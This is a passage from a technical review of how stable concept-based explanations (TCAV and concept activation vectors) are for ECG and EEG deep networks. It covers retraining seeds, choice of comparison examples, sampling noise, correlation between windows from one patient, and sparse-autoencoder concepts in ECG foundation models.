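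However, dropping the fibrillation windows changes the kind of irregularity the concept describes, as well as the label. In fibrillation, the intervals vary from beat to beat without a pattern, whereas irregular timing outside it usually has other causes, such as a premature beat followed by a pause. A positive score for the redefined concept might therefore reflect the network's tendency to mistake premature beats for fibrillation. The patients change too, since anyone who was in fibrillation all day no longer supplies examples. Jennah and colleagues make a similar point when they decline to say which version is more genuine.

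Taking half of the concept examples and half of the comparison examples from fibrillation would also keep p − q at zero, and the concept would include both kinds of irregularity. Comparing this version with the one built without fibrillation would help separate the effect of the label from that of the kind of irregularity. But irregular windows without fibrillation and regular windows with it may both be scarce, so the matched sets might be small.

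### Training the network again

The team then trained four more copies of AFNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. They repeated the analysis without fibrillation windows for each copy. They called a result a replication if it was significant and had the same direction in all five networks, and a reversal if it was significant in the original network and significant in the opposite direction in at least one of the others. They called all other results inconclusive.

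| Concept | Depth | Original network | Four retrained networks | Classification in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | Positive | 4 positive | Replication |
| Irregular timing | Middle | Negative | 1 negative, 2 positive, 1 not significant | Reversal |
| Irregular timing | Final | Positive | 2 positive, 2 not significant | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | Early | Positive | 4 positive | Replication |
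| Ectopic beats | Middle | Negative | 1 negative, 3 positive | Reversal |
| Ectopic beats | Final | Positive | 3 positive, 1 not significant | Inconclusive |
| Distance to rhythm change | Early | Positive | 1 positive, 3 negative | Reversal |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | Not significant | 4 negative | Replication |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | Negative | 1 negative, 2 positive, 1 not significant | Reversal |

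The paper reports three replications, four reversals and two inconclusive results, but under its own rule the correct counts are two, four and three. It counts distance to rhythm change in the middle block as a replication, but the rule requires a significant result in the original network, and this one was not significant. The mistake makes little difference to how stable this concept looks, since its sign was negative in all five networks, but it means that only early-block results met the paper's criterion for replication.

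The paper makes a second slip when checking how strict its rule is. One dissenting network is enough for a reversal, which seems harsh, so the team also tried higher thresholds. All four reversals remain if at least two networks must dissent. With a threshold of three, the paper reports only one remaining combination, but there are two: ectopic beats in the middle block and distance to rhythm change in the early block.

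The reversals do not depend on the harsh rule. If we count signs and ignore significance, the five networks split three to two in all four reversals, with the original network in the minority each time. A team that had trained only the original network would have published four significant results, each of which has the opposite sign in three of the other four networks.

The two replications are only limited evidence that the sign is stable across training runs. If each newly trained network had a 20 per cent chance of giving the opposite sign, all four would agree with the original 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). At the usual 5 per cent level, four agreements rule out only reversal rates above 53 per cent. Jennah and colleagues acknowledge that five networks can reveal instability but not measure how common it is.

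The paper presents its check across several models as new and compares itself with two earlier TCAV studies, by Lee and colleagues and by Brenner and colleagues, which each used one network. It does not mention Wagner and colleagues, who had already used ten and whose results were much more stable than the paper's. One likely reason is that their concepts were the criteria doctors use to assign the labels, so every network that learns the task has to learn something like them. Premature beats are less closely tied to detecting fibrillation, so networks may treat them differently and still get the answer right.

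Networks of similar accuracy can differ in other ways too. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, trained an ECG network with 20 random seeds. The average AUROC varied by only 4.1 percentage points, but the AUROC for supraventricular arrhythmias, a group of rhythm disorders, ranged from 0.766 to 0.969. Only 14 test recordings showed these arrhythmias, so a few recordings can change the AUROC a lot. But every network was tested on the same 14, so the differences come from training.

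Shkolnikov also describes a way to train without randomness, so that every run on the same hardware produces the same weights. This would make a TCAV result easier to reproduce, but not more robust, because a laboratory that always gets the same network would never see that a slightly different one reverses the score. In Shkolnikov's experiments, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.005 when the order of the training data changed and 0.012 when the patients in the training set changed. This suggests that the AFNet study may understate the variation, because Jennah and colleagues kept the patients the same.

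Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, found a similar weakness in attribution methods, using handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They retrained networks with a different seed or data order, then checked whether a simple classifier could tell which copy an explanation came from. They scored consistency as 100 per cent if the classifier could only guess and 0 if it was always right. The neural networks averaged about 33 per cent, which corresponds to a classifier that is right roughly five times out of six. This measure detects any systematic difference, even a harmless one, so a low score is not necessarily as serious as a concept switching from evidence for fibrillation to evidence against it.

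In the original TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues write that a meaningful concept should lead to scores that "behave consistently across training runs". These runs are repeated fits of the CAV on one fixed network, so they do not test whether the scores hold when the network changes. In the AFNet study, the original network passed this kind of test for all four results that later reversed.

A score that reverses may still be right for the network it came from, since each copy of AFNet may respond to ectopic beats differently. The reversals matter for broader claims, such as the claim that networks of this type treat premature beats as a sign of fibrillation, and for products whose makers retrain them periodically.

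### Changing the definition and the network together

All four reversals are among the six results that had survived the change of definition. With so few results this could easily be chance, but it shows that passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. The clearest case is distance to rhythm change in the final block. Once the fibrillation windows were removed, the team considered it the most convincing result, but three of the four new networks gave it the opposite sign, two of them significantly.

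Retraining the network reversed the sign of significant concept scores at least as often as redefining the concept did. Comparing each of the nine original results with those from four retrained networks gives 36 comparisons. In 10 of them, both scores were significant but had opposite signs. The same happened in one of the nine comparisons between concept definitions. These rates are rough because the comparisons share networks and recordings.

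The study's results also allow a comparison of definitions that the team does not discuss. A premature beat disturbs the timing of the heartbeat, so once the fibrillation windows are removed, "irregular timing" and "ectopic beats" are two definitions of much the same thing, the first based on the intervals between beats and the second on the beat labels. Their signs match in 14 of the 15 combinations of network and depth. They match even in the middle block, where both are negative in two networks and positive in the other three.

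The two concepts change sign together, which would not happen if the reversals were only noise in the CAVs. More likely, the networks differ, and the difference shows up under both definitions. A simpler explanation for the agreement is that the two concepts may share many of their windows, since CAVs built from the same windows will give the same result. Counting the shared windows would show how much this matters. The count would also affect the tally of results, because two of the four reversals and both replications come from this pair and may be only one reversal and one replication.

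The team's intended test of the concept definition is incomplete because they computed the scores with all windows only in the original network. The finding that six of nine results survived therefore comes from a single network, and the reversal for irregular timing in the final block could be typical of AFNet or peculiar to that copy. Running the analysis with all windows on the four other networks would help settle this and needs no further training. Each result would then have five scores for each definition, which would show whether redefinition moves the score in the same direction in every network.

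These results also come from one compact architecture and one database. Larger networks or 12-lead recordings like those in PTB-XL might give more stable signs, as might other kinds of concepts. *CADENCE* (2026), for example, learns its units from ECGs without labels, then matches them to diagnoses and measurements.

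## Changing which comparison examples a concept is set against

*Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* removed the fibrillation windows from both the concept examples and the comparison examples. An analyst can also replace only the comparison examples. The concept's name and examples then stay the same, but its CAV can change direction enough to reverse the score.

Researchers choose comparison examples in different ways. Kim and colleagues suggest random photos, and Wenkmann and Garreau draw theirs from the network's training data. *ConEx* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, uses examples of the other concepts as each concept's comparison examples, so adding one concept changes the CAVs of all the others. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) uses random images in one analysis and relative TCAV in another.

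### How the comparison mean enters the score

Write c for the concept mean and k for the comparison mean, so that the expected CAV in the formula of Schnoor and colleagues is c − k. With g for the gradient at one recording, the sensitivity is

S = g · c − g · k

A new comparison set with mean k′ adds g · (k − k′) to the sensitivity. The concept does not appear in this term. If several concepts share a comparison set, replacing it therefore changes all their sensitivities for a given recording by the same amount. (Scaling the CAVs to length 1 changes the amounts but not the signs.)

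Even so, the ranking of the concepts can change. Suppose spikes have a sensitivity of 0.5 in every recording, while theta rhythm has a sensitivity of 3 in half of the recordings and −1 in the other half. The TCAV score is then 1 for spikes and 0.5 for theta. If a new comparison set lowers every sensitivity by 1, spikes have −0.5 everywhere and score 0, while theta has 2 and −2 and still scores 0.5. Spikes now rank below theta, although the network and both sets of concept examples are the same.

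Schnoor and colleagues also show, on an image network, that a deliberately chosen comparison set can push scores up or down.

The formula holds only approximately for CAVs from a trained classifier. Schnoor and colleagues show that ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means when the penalty is strong. With weaker penalties the two directions can differ, because a classifier also adjusts its weights to cancel noise, as in the AFNet example. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call such noise a distractor and include the signals of other concepts in it.

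The spread of the comparison examples therefore matters as well as their mean. For example, suppose two uncorrelated activations are each higher by 1 on average in the concept examples. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, divides each difference by the variance within the groups, so if both variances are 1, the CAV is (1, 1). If a different set of comparison recordings has the same mean but many more eye movements, which raise the within-group variance of the second activation to 4, the CAV becomes (1, 0.25). For a recording with gradient (1, −2), the sensitivity changes from −1 to 0.5.

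Pahde and colleagues tested this on images by inserting artefacts, such as timestamps on photos of skin lesions, so they could calculate the concept's true direction. In every convolutional layer of one network, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the CAV from a support vector machine, although the support vector machine separated the groups better. Switching to the difference of means therefore removes the influence of the spread, but the mean of the comparison examples matters as much as before.

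### Separability depends on the comparison too

Schnoor and colleagues included a time-series experiment in their study. They generated series from a sine wave, a steady upward trend and noise:

y(t) = A · sin(2π · f · t) + T · t + noise

A is the height of the wave, f is its frequency and T is the slope of the trend. High or low values of these determined the classes, and the team trained a small network with three hidden layers to recognise the classes. They then set the concept "high frequency" against pure noise and trained a ridge regression on the activations at each layer.

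They aimed to predict how often this classifier would be wrong. The classifier turns each example into a single number and compares it with a threshold. If the numbers are normally distributed within each group, the error rate depends only on the two groups' means and variances. With groups of equal size and spread, means four standard deviations apart give an error of 2.3 per cent, and means one standard deviation apart give 31 per cent. The predicted error rates closely matched the observed ones across layers and penalty strengths.

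Two of those four quantities come from the comparison examples, so separability depends on both sets of examples, not on the concept alone. Pure noise is also an easy contrast because it has no regular oscillation, so a classifier could succeed by detecting any wave, whatever its frequency. Comparing high-frequency series with low-frequency ones would isolate the frequency, but the team did not report that comparison. The experiment supports the theory of classification error in time series, but it did not measure how a TCAV score changes when the comparison set does.

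### Why unrelated concepts can look alike

Using the same comparison set for two concepts can also make their CAVs more similar than the concepts are. In this example, the origin is the population centre, which is the average activation over all recordings of the relevant kind. Let a and b be the mean activations of two concepts, each at distance r from the centre and in perpendicular directions, so the concepts are unrelated. If the comparison mean k is exactly at the centre, the CAVs are a and b, and their cosine is 0.

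Now let k lie at distance d from the centre, perpendicular to both a and b. The comparison recordings might come from a hospital with a different amplifier, for example. The CAVs are a − k and b − k, and

(a − k) · (b − k) = a · b − a · k − k · b + k · k = d²

because the first three terms are zero. Each CAV has a squared length of r² + d², so

cosine = d² / (r² + d²)

The last column of the table gives the share of recordings for which the two sensitivities would have the same sign if gradients pointed in random directions.

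| Displacement d | Cosine | Angle | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 0.5 r | 0.20 | 78° | 56% |
| r | 0.50 | 60° | 67% |
| 2 r | 0.80 | 37° | 80% |
| 3 r | 0.90 | 26° | 86% |

Real gradients within a class tend to resemble one another, so the effect on scores may be larger or smaller than this.

An artefact shared by both sets of concept examples has the same effect. If it shifts both concept means by a vector m of length d, perpendicular to a and b, while the comparison mean stays at the centre, the CAVs are a + m and b + m, and their cosine is again d²/(r² + d²). Brenner and colleagues' filtered and simulated theta examples share such a property, because both lack most of the frequencies in the complete EEGs they are compared with. A cosine of 0.5 between the two theta CAVs could therefore arise even if the two sets of examples shared nothing except the missing frequencies.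 If the comparison examples had the same artefact, m would cancel out.

Chance can produce the same inflation. If three random samples of equal size are drawn from one population and one serves as the comparison set for the other two, no concept is present, but both CAVs contain the comparison sample's random deviation from the population mean. This deviation accounts for half of each CAV's expected squared length, so the cosine between the CAVs will be close to 0.5 in a layer with many activations. Using more examples shrinks the random deviations relative to a real concept, but it does not correct a comparison set whose true mean is displaced.

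*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes separating overly similar CAVs by adding a penalty during fitting that pushes them towards right angles. According to the paper, too strong a penalty would probably produce perpendicular directions that no longer represent the concepts. The method is also unsuitable for checking whether two definitions agree, since two good definitions of theta should have similar CAVs.

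### Random images against images without the concept

The best-controlled evidence comes from images, in Nicolson and colleagues' study of a network for melanoma, a skin cancer. Experts labelled each medical feature, such as vascular structures, as "regular", "irregular" or "absent". For each concept, the team used 70 images and computed 30 CAVs with each comparison set.

With random images, the classifiers for the medical concepts were 50 to 65 per cent accurate. With the absent images, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent. Part of this gain is to be expected, because some random images contain the concept. If a share p of them do, and the images are otherwise alike, the comparison mean moves towards the concept mean and the difference of means becomes

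CAV (random) = (1 − p) · CAV (absent)

With p = 0.3, the CAV is 30 per cent shorter, so it is harder to distinguish from noise, but it points in the same direction. In theory, then, choosing between random images and images without the feature need not change the score. In practice, lesions without the feature may also differ in other ways, such as being smaller or more often benign, which would shift the comparison mean.

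The directions did change. With absent images, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones, and zero or negative cosines with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random images. The team suspects that the shared comparison set was responsible. If so, a modest displacement would have been enough. Unrelated concepts reach a cosine of 0.11 when d is only 0.35 r. For exact opposites, whose means lie on opposite sides of the centre, the cosine is (d² − r²)/(d² + r²), so d has to be 1.1 r to reach the same value. These values of d are rough because the team's CAVs came from linear classifiers.

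A more favourable explanation is that the CAVs are correct but their names are too narrow. The comparison lesions have no vascular structures, so the CAVs for "regular" and "irregular" should both partly represent the presence of vascular structures. Comparing irregular with regular structures directly would remove this shared part.

The TCAV scores, however, did not differ noticeably between the two comparison sets. Irregular features scored high for melanoma with both, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores were similar across layers. Only the classifiers' accuracy and the directions of the CAVs gave the team reason to distrust both versions, because the result looked robust from the scores alone. Agreement between two comparison sets is weak evidence if neither yields a CAV that represents the concept.

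### Entangled and mutually exclusive concepts

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled when it also represents a concept other than the one in its name. They trained three networks on artificial images of coloured shapes. Colour and shape were independent in the first network's images, only triangles could be red in the second's, and red and triangle always occurred together in the third's. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first network, was slightly positive in the second, and was almost as high in the third as the similarity of a concept with itself.

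For the network trained on independent colours and shapes, only "stripes" and "triangles" scored high for the class "striped triangles". For the network trained on images where only triangles could be red, "red" scored high as well. This second network probably did not use red for this class, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, whatever their colour. Comparing the "red" examples with green and blue triangles would have helped, because "triangle" would then occur in both sets and cancel out, but no such images exist where red and triangle always coincide.

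The team also found negative cosines between colours and concluded that the network had learned that an object cannot be both red and blue. But the comparison set alone could produce this result. Random images contain all the colours, so subtracting their mean from the mean for red also subtracts some green and some blue. If a network encoded n colours in perpendicular directions of equal strength, and random images contained equal shares of each, the cosine between any two colour CAVs would be −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker negative cosines with six colours than with three. In EEG, the five stages of sleep and waking are also mutually exclusive, and their CAVs would have cosines of −0.25 under the same assumptions.

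### Changing the source of all the examples

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, changed the concept images and the comparison images at the same time. Using a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, they built CAVs for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box", from two public image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. In each collection, they trained a logistic regression to distinguish images with the concept from images without it.

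The classifiers worked well in both collections, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine given as 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in a table. The cosine was 0.267 for "ceiling", 0.006 for "bag" and −0.024 for "rock". If gradients pointed in random directions, two CAVs with cosines this low would give sensitivities of the same sign only slightly more than half the time. The paper does not report TCAV scores for the two collections.

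Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the difference to what the datasets contain. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show whole rooms. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images but 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images.

Other causes probably contributed. The CAVs came from logistic regression, which also responds to distractors, and these differ between the collections. Computing the CAVs as a difference of means might have given higher cosines. Sampling noise may also matter for rare concepts, since the training part of ADE20k contains only about 60 images with dogs. The experiment shows that two accurate classifiers for the same concept can point in very different directions, but not how much of the difference comes from the comparison images.

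The team recommends examples that resemble the network's training data. They test for this by retraining only the network's last layer to reproduce its original predictions on each collection. The retrained network did so for 75.7 per cent of ADE20k images and 63.7 per cent of Pascal images, which suggests that ADE20k is closer to the training data, though not very close.

### From images to recordings

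The algebra applies to any list of activations, whether the input is a photograph or an ECG. A displaced comparison mean or a shared artefact will therefore make CAVs from recordings look more alike too. The calculation is exact for CAVs computed as a difference of means and approximate for those from classifiers. The size of the effect depends on the network's values of d and r, which cannot be taken from the image studies. For their fist-movement network, Madsen and colleagues compared recordings from volunteers with recordings from hospital patients, so the displacement was probably large. However, left-fist and right-fist recordings had opposite effects, which shows that the displacement did not obscure the concepts.

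The clearest evidence that the comparison set matters for recordings comes from Brenner and colleagues' relative analysis, in which the results changed for four of the five EEG rhythms. We don't yet know how random and concept-absent recordings compare for the EEG and ECG networks. Brenner and colleagues used random EEGs, and the team behind the Korean heart-failure product used ECGs without the feature, but neither reported both versions. CAVs from ADE20k and Pascal were nearly perpendicular, but this may not hold for CAVs from different sets of recordings. Two hospitals' ECGs are probably more alike than two photo collections, since the electrodes sit in standard positions, but nobody has measured the cosines to check whether their CAVs are also more alike.

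Recordings also raise a question that single photographs do not, because "absent" can refer to a window or to a patient. Spike-free comparison windows can come from patients who have spikes at other times or from patients who have none. Write s for the effect of the spike on the activations, u for the average effect of everything else about the patients with spikes, such as their age, illness and medication, and u₀ for the same in patients without spikes:

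CAV, same patients = (s + u) − u = s

CAV, other patients = (s + u) − u₀ = s + (u − u₀)

Comparing windows from the same patients controls for their lasting characteristics, provided that each patient makes up the same share of both sets, but not for temporary states such as sleep. Spikes are often more frequent during sleep, so the CAV may still partly represent sleep unless the analyst also matches the windows by sleep stage.

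## Redrawing the examples: how much disagreement is sampling noise

A gap of 0.2 between the TCAV scores for marked and simulated spikes could be sampling noise, depending on how much each score varies when the examples are redrawn. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.08 across redraws, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.08 × √2 = 0.11, and chance alone would produce a gap of 0.2 or more about 8 per cent of the time. If each score's standard deviation is 0.03, chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

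### A stable CAV with an unstable score

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how much noise the comparison examples contribute. They keep the concept examples fixed and draw N comparison examples independently from the network's training data. For a CAV computed as a difference of means, the answer is exact:

variance of the CAV = (variance of a single comparison example) / N

Both variances are sums over all the activations in the layer. Using ten times as many comparison examples cuts the variance to a tenth and the standard deviation to about a third.

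For logistic regression, they prove the same rate for large N under four assumptions. The comparison examples must surround the concept's mean on all sides in activation space, and the CAV must approach a fixed vector as N grows. Two more technical assumptions are that the classifier's offset adjusts to the growing imbalance between the two sets and that extreme activations are rare. The theorem therefore assumes that the CAV converges and establishes only the rate.

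Each recording's sensitivity is a dot product with the CAV, so its variance also falls as 1/N. The variance of the TCAV score may not fall at that rate, because the score counts only whether each input's sensitivity is positive. If an input's sensitivity converges to exactly zero as N grows, it remains equally likely to be positive or negative, however small the fluctuations become. Wenkmann and Garreau call inputs whose sensitivity converges to zero or close to it borderline points.

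Because all inputs share the same CAV, borderline votes do not average out as independent coin tosses would. If 20 of the 100 inputs in a class are borderline, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.02 if their votes flipped independently, but 0.10 if they all flipped together.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on photographs, a table of census data, film reviews and models that combine images with text, but not on time series. They varied N from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each value, and repeated the experiment ten times. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/N throughout, while the variance of the scores stayed about constant in most settings, at levels that differed greatly between them. With support vector machines and N = 300, their fitted curves imply a score standard deviation of about 0.06 for texture concepts in one layer of an image network, but 0.27 for the concept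 "female" in a network that predicts income.

They attribute the plateau largely to borderline points, but the choice of classifier also seems to matter. In one layer of their film-review network, the fitted standard deviation at N = 300 is 0.15 with logistic regression and 0.04 with the difference of means.

They recommend the difference of means with as many comparison examples as possible for a stable direction, and several independent runs with a modest number of comparison examples each for a stable score, because averaging s runs divides the score's variance by s.

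### Replacing the vote with a smooth function

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues change the vote itself. They treat the sensitivity of one input as normally distributed across redraws, with a standard error that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. If an input's mean sensitivity is 0.4 standard errors above zero, its vote is positive with probability Φ(0.4) = 0.655, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The vote then has a standard deviation of √(0.655 × 0.345) = 0.48, close to 0.5, the maximum for any score between 0 and 1. Raising the mean to two standard errors, where the vote is positive 98 per cent of the time, would take 25 times as many examples.

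The smooth version replaces the vote with Φ(κ × sensitivity / standard error), where κ sets the steepness. With κ = 1 and a flat prior on the sensitivity, this value is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the expected score equals that of s averaged runs. The table shows the model's results for the same input, with the same total number of examples in every row.

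| Method | Expected score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One vote from all the examples | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Average of five votes, each from a fifth of the examples | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Smooth score matched to five runs (κ = 0.5) | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Smooth score as a probability (κ = 1) | 0.61 | 0.28 |

The standard error differs between inputs, so Schnoor and colleagues recommend estimating it separately for each one. They obtain it by projecting the CAV's estimated covariance onto the input's gradient.

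### What splitting the examples does to the score

Averaging five runs lowered the expected score in the table from 0.66 to 0.57. Each run has only a fifth of the examples, so its standard error is √5 times as large, and the mean sensitivity is now only 0.18 standard errors above zero. In general, if z is the number of standard errors with the full budget, the expected score after splitting it into s runs is

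expected score = Φ(z / √s)

A larger s always moves the expected score towards 0.5. For an input with z = 2, the expected score is 0.98 with one run, 0.81 with five and 0.61 with fifty. Going from one run to five also raises the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.17, because the result of each smaller run is much less certain than that of the single large one. The 1/s rule applies when each run stays the same size as s grows.

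Schnoor and colleagues therefore advise using all the examples to train one CAV and smoothing the vote, which contradicts the advice to split them across runs. The disagreement matters most when examples are scarce. An analyst with plenty of comparison recordings can add runs without using fewer recordings in each, which lowers the variance and doesn't change the expected score.

The same arithmetic can create a gap in scores between two definitions of a concept. Suppose that, in each run, an input's true sensitivity is 0.89 standard errors above zero when the concept is defined by labelled spikes. Its expected score, averaged over many runs, is 0.81. Simulated spikes need no labelling, so the analyst uses four times as many of them and four times as many comparison examples. If the true sensitivity and the spread of the examples are the same, the sensitivity is then 1.79 standard errors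 above zero and the expected score is 0.96. The gap of 0.15 comes entirely from the number of examples. Brenner and colleagues avoided this problem by using 75 examples for every concept.

### Redrawing the concept examples as well

Analysts often redraw only the comparison examples. Nicolson and colleagues, for instance, built 30 CAVs per concept from the same concept images and 30 different random sets. This leaves out part of the noise. For a difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the full variance as

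variance of the CAV = (variance of a comparison example) / n₁ + (variance of a concept example) / n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of comparison and concept examples. With 75 of each and equal spread, even an unlimited supply of comparison examples would only halve the variance. The other half depends on the concept examples, which in medicine are usually the scarce ones. Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the size of the concept set in a supplementary experiment, and found that larger sets gave steadier CAVs and sensitivities but not always steadier scores.

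Two definitions also differ in their concept examples, so a baseline that redraws only the comparison set underestimates sampling noise and makes the gap between the definitions look more meaningful than it is.

In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) measured how much CAVs change direction when the random examples are redrawn. Their method subtracts the mean of all the examples from the mean of the concept examples, which gives the same direction as the difference of means. They kept the same 60 images for each concept and paired them with 30 different samples of 60 random images. Across eight image networks, the average cosine between CAVs for the same concept ranged from 0.60 to 0.83. Support vector machines, which they could run on seven of those networks, gave only 0.22 to 0.45, although the two methods separated the examples about equally well. Part of the difference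 may come from the software, since the team's support vector machines involved random steps of their own. The pattern was similar for medical concepts in a chest X-ray network, with cosines of 0.79 for FastCAV and 0.46 for support vector machines.

These cosines look more reassuring than they should, because all the CAVs for a concept share the same 60 concept images. Like a shared comparison set, these can produce a cosine of about 0.5 through sampling error alone, even with no concept present. For a difference of means with equal numbers and equal spread on both sides, the correction is simple:

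cosine with both sets redrawn ≈ 2 × (cosine with only the comparison set redrawn) − 1

The 0.79 for chest X-rays becomes 0.58, and the range of 0.60 to 0.83 becomes roughly 0.2 to 0.7. If the CAVs for filtered and simulated theta rhythm had a cosine of 0.5, the agreement could be poor, or it could be as high as the sample size allows. We could find out which by redrawing both sets of examples within each definition.

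### How many examples to use

Published advice on the number of examples varies widely. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 per concept, because their classifiers' accuracy remained high with more examples than that. They also found that using more random sets narrowed the spread of the accuracies without changing the average, and they used 100 sets in their last experiment. But accuracy is a poor guide to the stability of a score. Their support vector machines averaged 87 per cent accuracy on one network, while the average cosine between redraws was only 0.40.

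*Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) reports that earlier recommendations ranged from 10 to 50 images. In its own tests, average importance scores were 0.098, 0.084 and 0.115 with 10, 20 and 50 examples per concept, showing no clear trend. The researchers chose a minimum of 20, partly because a higher threshold excluded too many concepts. While 63 concepts had at least 20 examples, only 43 had 50. Clinical researchers face the same trade-off between examples per concept and number of concepts when events are rare.

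Wenkmann and Garreau found that the layer, the scaling of the activations and the strength of the classifier's penalty all changed the amount of noise at a given number of examples, N, so they advise analysts to work out the required N again for each new network or layer.

### Differences that more examples do not remove

A gap between two definitions has a systematic part and a random part. For the CAVs of definitions A and B, built from independent samples,

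expected squared distance = (distance between the long-run CAVs)² + variance of A + variance of B

More examples shrink the two variances and leave the first term unchanged. If the definitions capture different things, larger samples make the disagreement clearer.

Schnoor and colleagues observed this in experiments on bird photographs. They tested ten attributes and ten bird classes on three trained networks, with 40, 160 or 400 examples per CAV and 250 redraws in each setting. The ordinary TCAV score varied most throughout, and the smooth score matched to five runs varied least. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts. The variance of every type of score fell as the number of examples grew, though generally more slowly than 1/N, so the plateau that Wenkmann and Garreau describe is not inevitable.

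The team also compared the scores with two reference directions for each attribute. The pooled reference subtracts the mean of the birds without the attribute from the mean of the birds with it. Since some species have the attribute more often than others, this direction may partly represent species. The balanced reference makes the comparison within each species and then averages the results. The two references sometimes gave considerably different scores for the same attribute and class. The error of some smooth scores, measured against the balanced reference, rose slightly as the number of examples grew. The CAVs were converging on the pooled direction, and the reduced noise made the distance between the two directions more visible.

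Patients in clinical data can cause the same problem as species. If a few patients supply most of the spikes, a pooled CAV may partly represent those patients, and adding more of their spikes will not correct it. The formulas for sampling noise also don't account for the choice of comparison population or the variation between retrained networks.

### Several windows from one patient

The 1/N rule assumes independent examples, but windows cut from one patient's recording resemble one another. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) trained one network to recognise Alzheimer's disease and another to detect seizures. When segments from the same person appeared in both the training and test data, the test results greatly overstated how well the networks would do on new people. They also reviewed 63 studies that applied deep learning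 to EEG and found that most had split their data this way.

For a CAV, the cost is a smaller effective sample. If each patient supplies m windows and any two windows from one patient have a correlation of ρ, then n windows are worth

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. In the intensive-care study, the 599 hourly steps behind the 24-hour definition of kidney injury came from about 81 patients, or 7.4 steps each. Activations probably change little from one hour to the next. If ρ were 0.9, the 599 steps would be worth about 89 independent examples, hardly more than the number of patients. Sampling the records more densely would not help, because the effective number can never exceed the number of patients divided by ρ.

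Redrawing windows from the same patients, as in the AFNet study, does not capture the noise that comes from which patients were sampled. A better baseline redraws whole patients, with all their windows. Tests of separability should also keep each patient's windows together, because a classifier can score well by recognising a patient whose windows appear in both the training and test sets. Brenner and colleagues kept each person's recordings together when validating their main network, but do not report doing so for the concept classifiers.

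Grouping by patient also requires reliable patient identifiers. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* describes a dataset that reuses identifiers across diagnostic folders, so the researchers had to combine the identifier with the diagnosis to tell people apart.

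## Concepts discovered inside ECG and EEG foundation models

All the concept definitions so far began with recordings that an analyst had chosen. An analyst can also start from the network, learning which patterns recur in its activations and then looking for clinical terms that fit them. Finding the patterns requires no concept or comparison examples, but naming them requires labels. Most of this work concerns foundation models, which are large networks trained on unlabelled recordings and then used for many tasks. BENDR, which Madsen and colleagues used, is one example.

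### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for finding concepts in these models is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few parts at a time. Single activations are poor candidates for concepts because each can help represent several unrelated properties. This happens when a layer represents more properties than it has activations, which it can do provided that few of the properties occur together.

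*CADENCE* describes an autoencoder for CSFM, a foundation model for 12-lead ECGs. CSFM cuts each lead into 100-millisecond pieces, which gives 1,200 pieces per ten-second ECG. Each piece has 768 activations in each of six layers. The autoencoder processes the activations x of one piece as follows.

1. It multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, which gives 8,192 values, one for each feature in its "dictionary".
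2. It keeps the largest values, on average 128 per piece, and sets the rest to zero.
3. It rebuilds x from the features that remain:

x ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z₈₁₉₂w₈₁₉₂

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i in this piece, wᵢ is the feature's direction (of length 1) and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between x and its reconstruction.

The dictionary for the last layer, trained on 9 million pieces from 150,000 ECGs, accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variance in the activations. About a fifth of its features were "dead", meaning hardly ever active. The team tried four dictionary sizes, and with 32,768 features, 70 per cent were dead. The analyst no longer chooses examples, but still chooses the size of the dictionary and the number of active features.

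### Matching features to clinical terms

CADENCE took its diagnoses from keywords in the ECG machine's text reports. For each ECG, it recorded each feature's highest value in any piece, since an average would dilute a brief event such as a premature beat. For each diagnosis, it then picked the feature whose highest value best separated ECGs with the diagnosis from those without it. The table gives AUROCs for the last layer.

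| Diagnosis | Best single feature | Best single activation | All features together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow heartbeat (sinus bradycardia) | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.991 |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.979 | 0.891 | 0.990 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.954 | 0.910 | 0.974 |
| Premature ventricular beats | 0.904 | 0.805 | 0.946 |
| Inferior heart attack | 0.830 | 0.642 | 0.943 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 0.684 | 0.631 | 0.875 |

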